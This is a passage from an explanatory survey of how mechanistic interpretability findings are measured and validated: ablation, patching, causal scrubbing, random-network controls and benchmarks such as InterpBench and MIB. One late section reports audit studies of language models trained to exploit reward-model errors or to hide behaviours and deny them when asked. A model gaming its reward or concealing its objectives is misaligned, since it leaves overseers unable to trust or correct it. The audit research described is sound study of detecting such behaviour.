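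These experiments ablated whole layers and covered only factual recall, so 70% isn't a general correction factor. McGrath and colleagues also suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers also counteract each other in ordinary runs. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's contribution to the residual stream tended to point partly against the previous layer's. The cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions averaged about −0.2. If the two were equally large, the second would cancel about a fifth of the first.

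Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer causes the next layer's response by scaling the first layer's contribution to between zero and twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew or shrank roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer could push in the same direction as the missing contribution. They caution that removing it entirely puts the network in a state it never normally reaches, and that this last response may come from a separate mechanism. Neighbouring layers in GPT-2 didn't oppose each other this way, so its backup heads must work differently.

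Measuring direct effects does not avoid the problem, because a layer can have a large direct effect on a logit that the next layer largely erases. Researchers who report both the direct and the total effect can at least see when the two differ.

### Scores that depend on the test

Zhang and Nanda tested how much patching results depend on the way researchers corrupt the prompt. One method adds random noise to the network's representation of the important words, and another replaces those words with similar ones, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower". With noise, the MLP blocks around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL appeared especially important for recalling facts, which agreed with earlier work that used noise to locate facts for editing. With replacement words, the peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. The highest value was two to five times larger with noise than with replacement words.

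Zhang and Nanda had evidence that noise disrupts more than the information it is meant to remove. On the task with John and Mary, the name movers normally gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. When a name was replaced, they attended just as strongly to the name that was now correct. With noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Noise also made one early head appear to hurt performance, though other evidence indicated that it helped. But noise didn't always exaggerate the results. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim that results from noise are illusory.

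The choice of score can hide a component. One head in GPT-2 Small makes the correct name less likely. After Zhang and Nanda replaced a name in the prompt, the model gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so patching this head could lower that probability by at most 0.03. The head's effect was −0.022, too small to meet their detection threshold. Logits have no such lower limit, and the logit difference did detect the head. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words in the prompt and measuring the logit difference where possible.

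The result also depends on which words the researcher corrupts. Patching missed most of the three name movers when Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", but almost every version of the test found all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead. Patching several layers together typically produced peaks at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately, so a peak for a group of five layers shouldn't count as evidence about the layer in the middle.

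Miller and colleagues found the same kind of sensitivity when they evaluated whole circuits. Wang and others had reported that the circuit for choosing between names recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They had replaced the heads outside the circuit with their average activations, but only at certain word positions. Miller and colleagues varied the test:

| Change to the original test | Change in the circuit's score |
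|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ablate at every word position | Lower |
| Average over more sentences for mean ablation | Higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

Some versions gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating connections at the specified positions, which best matched the original description of the circuit, gave a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. The scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average by overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others.

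Different tests may give different results because they concern different tasks. Miller and colleagues partly agree, and give the example of a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Both results are right if the researcher says which ablation they used.

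This reply explains why different replacement values lead to different circuits, but it is a much weaker defence of a score that rises because someone averaged percentages instead of logits. Results are also hard to compare across studies. Miller and colleagues summarised the tests in seven earlier studies and found that no two were identical. More recently, *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for using patching to repair unsafe answers, reported that current methods are still sensitive to their settings.

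### Testing what a component computes

An ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing test a specific hypothesis about that.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a* + *b* + *c*, and the hypothesis is that one component holds the sum *a* + *b*. To test this with an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 4 but gives the component the activation it had on 5 + 3 + 0. If the hypothesis is right, the network should add 8 and 4 and answer 12. If the component holds only *a*, the answer should be 5 + 2 + 4 = 11. The metric is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer. A prediction of a particular number is much less likely to come true by accident than a prediction that the score will fall.

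Causal scrubbing, which Chan and others introduced in 2022, makes swaps that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is right. For example, *a* + *b* is 3 in both 3 + 0 + 9 and 1 + 2 + 4, so if the component holds *a* + *b*, copying its activation from the first sum into the second should leave the answer at 7. If it held only *a*, the answer would become 9. The metric is how much of the network's performance remains after many such swaps.

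A component that does nothing would also leave the answer at 7. A full scrubbing test guards against this by replacing the activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from random inputs, so the answer would go wrong if it depended on the original activations. But a full test has to treat every path through the network separately. Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test impractical.

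Both tests can also fail to separate hypotheses that agree on all the inputs tried. A component that adds correctly only up to 10 would pass any test with small numbers. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translation into Spanish. In an invented set of training sentences, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the network choose the masculine "el" might represent either property, and no swap between these sentences could show which. The neuron is a sign of bias if it represents "doctor", because the network is then inferring gender from a profession, but not if it represents "male". A sentence about a male nurse would help to decide between the two.

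### A five-part scorecard

Because researchers use so many incompatible metrics, Barez and colleagues propose reporting results on five dimensions together:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a metric |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's scores for components match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components explain? | Share of inputs on which intervening on them has at least a chosen effect |
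| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds, settings or paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the components responsible for the behaviour? | Necessity, sufficiency and specificity |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting what the model will do |

The stability metric for paraphrases, for instance, is one minus the ratio of the variance of the component's effect to the average squared effect. If ablating a component lowers the score by 0.6 on two wordings of a question and has no effect on a third, the variance is 0.08 and the average squared effect is 0.24, so the stability is 0.67. The average drop of 0.4 would not show that the ablation had no effect on one wording.

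The last dimension also includes debugging utility, which is how much more often people fix a model's errors when they have an explanation. An explanation could do well on every other dimension and still not help people fix more errors.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics aren't the only reasonable choices and that any threshold for success is partly arbitrary. They also note that evaluating all five dimensions may take too many resources for large studies, that experiments with people are slow and subjective, and that a method that does well on factual recall may do badly on reasoning. They describe the scorecard as a starting point for shared standards.

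The scorecard uses the measured effects of interventions as the ground truth for evaluating other scores, so redundancy can also make its results misleading. Ablating either of the two interchangeable heads alone has no effect, so a method that correctly identified both as sources of the answer would get a poor faithfulness score. Testing the heads together would correct this, but only a researcher who already suspected that they belong together would know to do so.

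### What a result from an intervention covers

Interventions address one of the four meanings of "what was this part trained to do?", namely what the component contributes to. Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing also give some evidence about what it responds to, since they test which property of the input it carries. None of these methods shows which training data shaped the component, because two networks with identical weights would give identical results in every test even if their training data differed. The methods also don't settle what a permanent change to the weights would do.

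A component's measured contribution always depends on the set of inputs, the replacement value and the score. For example, an experiment on the hypothetical legal neuron might show that replacing its activation in 300 contract sentences with its average over other contracts makes the model less likely to capitalize "Tenant". The experiment would not show what the neuron does in emails, where its role might be different.

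## Whether a good score singles out one explanation

Even if a circuit gets the best possible result for the chosen inputs, replacement value and score, a different circuit might do equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could determine it. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 can't work out either number, however precisely they measure the total. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable only if no incompatible explanation fits the evidence equally well.

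Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, count two explanations as incompatible if they simplify the same behaviour in the same way but describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of explanations, gives the example of a network with one input, which is 0 or 1, and two components, A and B, that each copy it. The output is 1 if either copy is 1. The output is still correct when B is set to zero, so A is a perfect circuit on its own. B is also a perfect circuit on its own, as are A and B together. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't single out one explanation, because A and B are the same size.

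Further tests can rule out some explanations. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas it would output 0 if B alone determined the output. The same test on B rules out A alone, leaving only the circuit that contains both components. In a large network, researchers usually don't know in advance which extra test would separate the candidates.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

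Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit.

They searched in two directions. Starting from the location, they kept every circuit that still computed XOR perfectly after they deleted the rest of the network, then tried to interpret each of its neurons as a logic gate. Starting from the algorithm, they chose a combination of gates and looked for neurons that behaved like those gates under interchange interventions. Neither search gave a unique answer:

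| Question | Explanations with a perfect score |
|---|---|
| Which circuit computes XOR? | 85 circuits |
| Which gates do the neurons in a circuit compute? | 536 readings per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network use? | Both of the two algorithms tested |
| Where in the network is the algorithm? | 159 locations and readings, for the two algorithms together |

A neuron can be read as more than one logic gate because a gate has only two output values and an activation can have many. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0 when both are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If everything above 0.5 counts as "on", the neuron is an OR gate. If only values above 1.5 count, it is an AND gate. Both readings fit the activations perfectly, but they lead to different readings of the neurons in the next layer.

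Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in a connection that has no effect, so the totals probably overstate the number of interesting alternatives. The result for algorithms doesn't depend on such details. Méloux and colleagues tested only two of the 56 XOR formulas they listed, and both matched the network perfectly.

They then repeated the searches on many networks. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a location, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

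Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. The problem may therefore be less severe in language models, which have to use the same components for many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. Yavuz (2026) reports in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* that Chen and others have since found sparse, faithful circuits with different structures for the same task in large language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may be unrepresentative, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why.

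### Maps that can match any algorithm

Each gate in the XOR network corresponded to particular neurons, but in a larger network a quantity such as *a* + *b* may be spread over a whole layer. Researchers then need an alignment. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines this as a choice of network variables for each variable in the algorithm, and a function that translates the values of those network variables into values of the algorithm's variable.

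Distributed alignment search learns part of this alignment by training. A reversible map φ converts a layer's activations *h* into a new list of numbers. The researcher replaces some of these numbers with the corresponding ones from another input, converts the list back with φ⁻¹ and lets the network continue. Training adjusts φ, but not the network, until the network gives the answers the algorithm predicts. The metric, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of held-out swaps on which the network's answer matches the algorithm's prediction.

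The original method used only linear maps, which here rotate or reflect the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be arbitrarily complicated, then for any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task, some φ matches the two perfectly. The result holds under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that for every possible output each layer has some activations that lead to it, and that the network has enough parts in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

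The addition example illustrates why. In a swap between 1 + 2 + 4 and 5 + 3 + 0, the algorithm predicts 8 + 4 = 12. Since no two inputs share the same activations, φ can in principle identify both sums. The mixed list of numbers after the swap need not correspond to any real input, so φ⁻¹ can do the addition itself by mapping the list to whatever activations make the later layers output 12, as predicted.

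Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a network judged whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the accuracy of the alignment fell sharply in the network's third layer, which would suggest that the comparisons happened earlier. With a non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location depended on the map. The most complicated map still scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

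The experiments on choosing between two names used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The two smallest never learned the task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm with models of all sizes, and reached 100% on models with random weights. The proof assumed that the network could perform the task, so these results show that the problem also occurs in networks the theorem doesn't cover.

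*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses an older version of the problem. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if a system runs a program whenever its physical states can be matched to the program's states, almost anything runs almost any program. Philosophers have usually replied that the match must meet stricter conditions, such as holding for what the system would do in other circumstances or, as David Chalmers proposed, matching each part of a program's state separately. But interchange interventions already test what a network would do with different activations, so conditions of this kind don't seem to be enough without a limit on the map.

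Sutter and colleagues agree that the problem does not arise if φ must be linear. In the largest Pythia model, a linear map came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and its score roughly followed the model's ability. A complicated map scored almost perfectly throughout. The researchers are inclined to take this as support for linear maps but say they can't justify the inference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so even a linear map may add something the model lacks. There is also evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map would miss those concepts.

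A map can also be tested on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on others, it scored low, as one would expect if it had memorised the training names. Limiting the map therefore makes the score somewhat more informative, but the limit adds an assumption about how the network stores information. An accuracy of 95% with a linear map is evidence for the algorithm only to the extent that this assumption is right. Choosing how complex a probe can be raises the same problem.

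### Groups of neurons in language models

Yavuz's small, single-author preprint began with a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but it answered "Simba" when Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. The first group evidently mattered, but the demonstration didn't show whether all 18 neurons were needed or whether others could have had the same effect. Yavuz tested groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, because 12 neurons have only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets.

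In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities. The score was the logit difference between the correct and wrong letters. Yavuz chose the 12 neurons mainly for the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing all 12 lowered the score by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The chosen neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and zeroing the group had a similar effect on ten new questions.

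But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the score changed by no more than about 1%. The activations hardly varied from one question to another, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of only 0.12. The model needed the neurons' steady output to answer, but there was no sign that they carried information about Paris or Stockholm. Someone who had compared them only with random neurons could easily have labelled them "capital city neurons".

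The second study used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer flipped if the model then preferred the intermediate name to the right answer. Yavuz tested every subset of the 12:

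| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the full group flipped | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions 12 random neurons flipped | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flipped the answer | 1 to 6 neurons | 1 to 8 neurons | 1 to 7 neurons |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each flipped the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

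In most of these cases, it would be misleading to claim that "these 12 neurons" are responsible for the answer, because a few neurons were usually enough and a completely different few would often have worked too.

The separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions on which the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation, but simple arithmetic would produce it. Suppose each of four neurons lowers the lead by 2 logits. If the lead is 3, any two neurons can flip the answer, so the four form two separate pairs that each flip it. If the lead is 5, flipping the answer takes three neurons, and any two sets of three must overlap.

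This also limits what we can conclude about uniqueness from the result. Within each group, the sum of the neurons' individual effects predicted the effect of a subset fairly well. The 12 neurons could all be contributing to a single mechanism, with either half strong enough to determine the answer. That would differ from the XOR network, in which two incompatible algorithms fitted equally well.

Part of the patch's effect came from plain disruption rather than from supplying the name "Simba", since activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the lead, typically by 85% to 92%. The groups were still somewhat specific to their own questions. They worked on rephrased versions but had little effect on other questions, even with activations from the right first step. These results come from three small models and at most 11 questions each. Yavuz also identified the separate subsets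 from logits, without checking the text the models would write.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain whose signals seemed related to the people's emotions. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. If no real effect exists and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false positives. *Dead Salmons* uses the name for a similar check on interpretability methods. The check is to run the whole method on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and see whether the method still produces an explanation. The randomised networks that exposed flaws in some saliency maps are one example of such a system.

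In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. A language model then described 100 features per SAE and used each description to judge whether marked words in a text activated the feature. Among the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the network fresh random numbers every time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation. The scores then fell almost to chance.

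The control suggests that an SAE can score well by learning features for single words. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word, and "active on the word *short*" is an easy description to get right. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that is active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, while features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The SAEs therefore found different features in the trained models, but the usual scores did not reveal the difference.

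Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the SAE random instead of the network. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values, in another they fixed the encoder weights, and in a third they let the directions move only slightly from a random start. These versions came close to ordinary SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B:

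| Test | Partly random SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts without side effects | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, because its directions still had considerable room to learn. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, but this allows a similarity of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting one. All three versions also trained the parts that weren't fixed. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the tests are too easy than that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

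Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 present at a time, and gave each SAE the right number of features and the right sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, the most common ones. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but another design explained 67% of the variance and found only 3 of the 3,200. An SAE with a good reconstruction score can therefore have recovered nearly all of the features or almost none.

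*Dead Salmons* has similar results for probes. Its experimenters trained linear probes on BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. They calculated a p-value as

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (number of random copies + 1).

If 3 of the 100 copies did at least as well as the trained model, *p* would be 4/101, or about 0.04. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but the difference from the random copies was not statistically significant on any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

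The other layers may still contain grammatical information. The words themselves carry a lot of information about sentiment and parts of speech, and much of it survives random layers. Comparing a probe with guessing therefore doesn't separate what was already in the input from what the network computed. In a third experiment, on Pythia-160M, probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from the trained word representations alone, explaining about 45% of the variance. This fell to about 38% after the last random layer but stayed higher in the model's trained layers. The model had therefore learned to preserve or improve the information about location, though the effect was much smaller than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

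### Explanations as statistical estimates

*Dead Salmons* proposes treating an explanation like any other statistical estimate, with a stated target, a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with alternatives. Researchers would begin by choosing a set of questions about the network, the kinds of explanation they will accept, and a measure of error, *D*. The error of an explanation *e* is then

*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, the answer *e* predicts).

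For interchange interventions, each question is what the network will answer after a given swap, and *D* is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Interchange intervention accuracy is then 1 − *L*. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest *L*. If several tie for the lowest, researchers should report all of them.

The remedy for a tie between explanations depends on its cause. If the candidates are too flexible, as with complicated maps and large probes, researchers can restrict them. If the network really has several routes to the same output, researchers need to test the explanations on more questions. Adding questions can rule out explanations that had scored perfectly, as in the network with two copies of its input, but it can never make an imperfect explanation perfect.

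Even if each failure only shows a fault in a particular method that better methods will fix, *Dead Salmons* rightly points out that many of the fixes so far, such as smaller probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical. But the paper's own proposal, comparing results against a random network, is a weak test, and the paper calls it a low bar. A method can pass it easily and still be unable to choose between two algorithms that a trained network might be using.

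### When several explanations are good enough

Some researchers doubt that uniqueness matters. An explanation could be useful for predicting or controlling what the network does, even if another explanation works equally well. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

The comparison with physics is only partly reassuring, because the two versions of mechanics predict the same result for every experiment, while two circuits with the same score match only on the tests that researchers have run. In the network with two copies of its input, an alarm for when the input is 1 can monitor either A or B. But someone who believes that A is the whole mechanism, and removes it to stop the network from reporting the input, will find that the network still reports it.

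A non-unique explanation is therefore good enough for a purpose if all the candidates would lead to the same decision. It is least adequate when the question is what a particular component does. If "AND gate" and "OR gate" both fit a neuron perfectly, the score is no reason to prefer either label. To work out what training shaped the neuron to do, a developer first needs to know at least which label is correct.

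### Controls

The experiments suggest several checks that researchers could report alongside a score:

- Run the whole method on networks with random weights, and compare the score with theirs as well as with guessing. With 20 such networks the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, just under 0.05. Randomising a single block, or using a partly trained copy, tests more specific alternatives.
- For SAEs, include versions with random directions or encoders, and measure whether the features are tied to single words.
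- When intervening on a group of neurons, add activations from other inputs to the usual tests with zeros and random groups.
- Report how small a subset has the same effect, whether separate subsets have it too, and how far the model was from changing its answer to begin with.
- When learning a map between an algorithm and a network, start with a simple one, say what it assumes, and test it on names or objects that were absent from its training.
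- Test rival explanations with the same metric, and report every one that does equally well.

Most of these checks take little compute, but testing every subset is practical only for small groups. Yavuz's 12 neurons have 4,096 subsets, Goodfire's 18 have 262,144, and a group of 30 has more than a billion.

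## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known, and shared benchmarks

Comparisons with random networks and rival explanations can expose a weak metric, but they can't confirm that the best-scoring explanation is correct. To confirm that, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. For years they relied instead on circuits worked out by hand, such as the one GPT-2 Small uses to choose between the names John and Mary. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) checked that circuit by replacing each component's activation with its value on another input. Some components outside the circuit changed the answer more often than some inside it. The first MLP block changed it 99.9% of the time, yet researchers had graded search methods against a circuit that omitted this block, so a method that found it would have lost marks.

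### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a chip whose mechanism was already known from its engineering. They simulated the MOS 6502, which was used in early home computers and games consoles. One of the methods was the lesion study, in which scientists infer what a brain area does from the abilities lost when it is injured. Jonas and Kording disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether it could still run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

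Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. No transistor in the chip is dedicated to a game. They carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, that one game needed and the others didn't. By the usual logic of lesion studies, though, a transistor whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong would be a "Donkey Kong transistor", with a perfect specificity of 1 when the other two games are the controls. The measurements were correct, but it would be a mistake to describe a part's function using only the behaviours that someone chose to test.

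### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the transformer's mechanism is known. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. The compiler turns operations on individual tokens into MLP blocks, and operations that gather information from other tokens into attention heads. It also reserves separate directions in the residual stream for each of the program's variables, so researchers know what every number stands for.

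One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On the input x, a, c, x, it should output 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. In the compiled network, an MLP block first writes 1 for every x and 0 for every other token, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages these values over all tokens up to and including the current one. The network's other two layers do nothing, so a method that searches for the circuit should return that block and head.

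Lindner and colleagues note that the developers of ACDC, the automated search that removes connections one at a time, used Tracr to evaluate it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that ACDC fully recovered the circuits of toy models when it replaced activations with zeros. This test was easy because, according to Gupta and colleagues, most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, so an unused component often outputs zero already. The 2023 tests, which included compiled networks and a few circuits found by hand, showed no significant difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, a rival method that learns which components it can switch off.

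Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by training a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The network for counting x's still worked almost perfectly with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The original used a separate direction for each position a token could move to, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single number. The program therefore no longer described exactly how the network worked, and nobody could have detected this from the network's accuracy. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as a "minimum bar" for a method.

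### Networks trained to follow a circuit

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow chosen circuits, nearly all of them from Tracr programs. They first assigned each step of a program to a component, leaving some components without a role. Training then lowered three losses:

- The behaviour loss is lower when the network gives the right output on ordinary inputs.
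- The interchange loss is lower when copying an assigned component's activation from another input changes the output as the same swap would change it in the program.
- The strictness loss is lower when copying an unassigned component's activation from another input leaves the output correct.

An earlier training method lacked the strictness loss. Suppose a network should compute 3*x* + 2 in one component, but of two unassigned components, one adds *x* and the other subtracts it. These effects cancel, so the network's output is always correct, and the network passes every swap on the assigned component. Only a swap on one of the unassigned components would reveal that they affect the output.

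Unlike ordinary training, this procedure includes loss terms for particular components. The loss therefore specifies what those components were trained to do, at least on the training inputs.

In the 16 networks that Gupta and colleagues evaluated, the assigned circuits predicted the effects of swaps well. Swapping a component outside the circuit usually changed no outputs and never changed more than 9% of them. Zero ablation, which sets a component to zero, had much larger effects in one network, where half of the components outside the circuit each changed at least 75% of the outputs. The strictness loss allows an unassigned component to make a constant contribution, which zero ablation removes. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be entirely true, but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

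They then used the 16 networks to compare methods that score connections, using AUC to measure how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing (*p* ≈ 0.0004). With a network drawn at random for each method, ACDC would score higher about 74% of the time. It also beat plain attribution patching, the gradient shortcut, but not the version that averages gradients between two inputs. The benchmark therefore showed a difference between two methods that the easier tests had not.

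Plain attribution patching may have done badly for a reason specific to these networks. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks' gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap in the validation data gave the right answer.

### Planted triggers and habits

Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a larger model and ask others to find it. Those who planted it know what the behaviour is and how it arose, but not which components are responsible.

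Casper and others (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. Each trojan made the classifier choose a particular class whenever a trigger appeared, such as a small patch or a visual style. The researchers tested methods that generate images to show what the network associates with a class. People used these images to pick the trigger from eight options. They were right 49% of the time with the best method, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Casper and others also tried 16 input attribution methods, which often failed to highlight the trigger even on images that contained it.

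More recent tests use language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and others trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that found it had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions. The successful teams' techniques included SAEs, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to draw out the behaviour. With one model and four teams, the result can't show how much the SAEs added.

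*AuditBench* (2026) made this comparison on a larger scale, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and would not admit to it when asked. An automated investigator searched for the behaviour with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't make the investigator more successful. Models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. A success rate on one set of planted behaviours may therefore be a poor guide to success on another set, and a worse one for behaviours that nobody planted.

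### Comparing methods by intervention

The correct mechanism of an ordinary language model is unknown, so a benchmark can only compare methods by what happens when researchers intervene on the components each method selects. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), does this for four tasks: choosing between two names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions. It uses four public language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and a small InterpBench-style transformer whose circuit is known.

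The first of the benchmark's two tracks is for finding circuits. It defines the faithfulness of a circuit *C* as

*f*(*C*) = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)],

where *m* is a logit difference, *N* is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The result depends on how large a circuit the researcher allows. Mueller and colleagues therefore measured *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and calculated two areas. With *C*ₖ as the circuit that contains a share *k* of the connections,

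circuit performance ratio = ∫₀¹ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*

circuit-model distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*.

Suppose *f* is 0 with no connections, 1.2 with half of them and 1 with all of them. Averaging neighbouring values gives a performance ratio of 0.85 and a distance of 0.35. At half size, the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which improves the performance ratio but worsens the distance. The performance ratio is for finding components that help the model do the task, and the distance is for reproducing the model's behaviour, including the effects of any components that hurt performance.

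Both areas depend mostly on large circuits, because half of the range lies between 50% and 100% of the connections. Randomly chosen connections have a distance of about 0.75, the same as circuits that recover nothing up to half size and then improve steadily. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 1% of the connections and everything from 2% onwards would have a distance of about 0.01. An excellent score is therefore weak evidence that a method can find very small circuits.

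These are some of the results for choosing between names:

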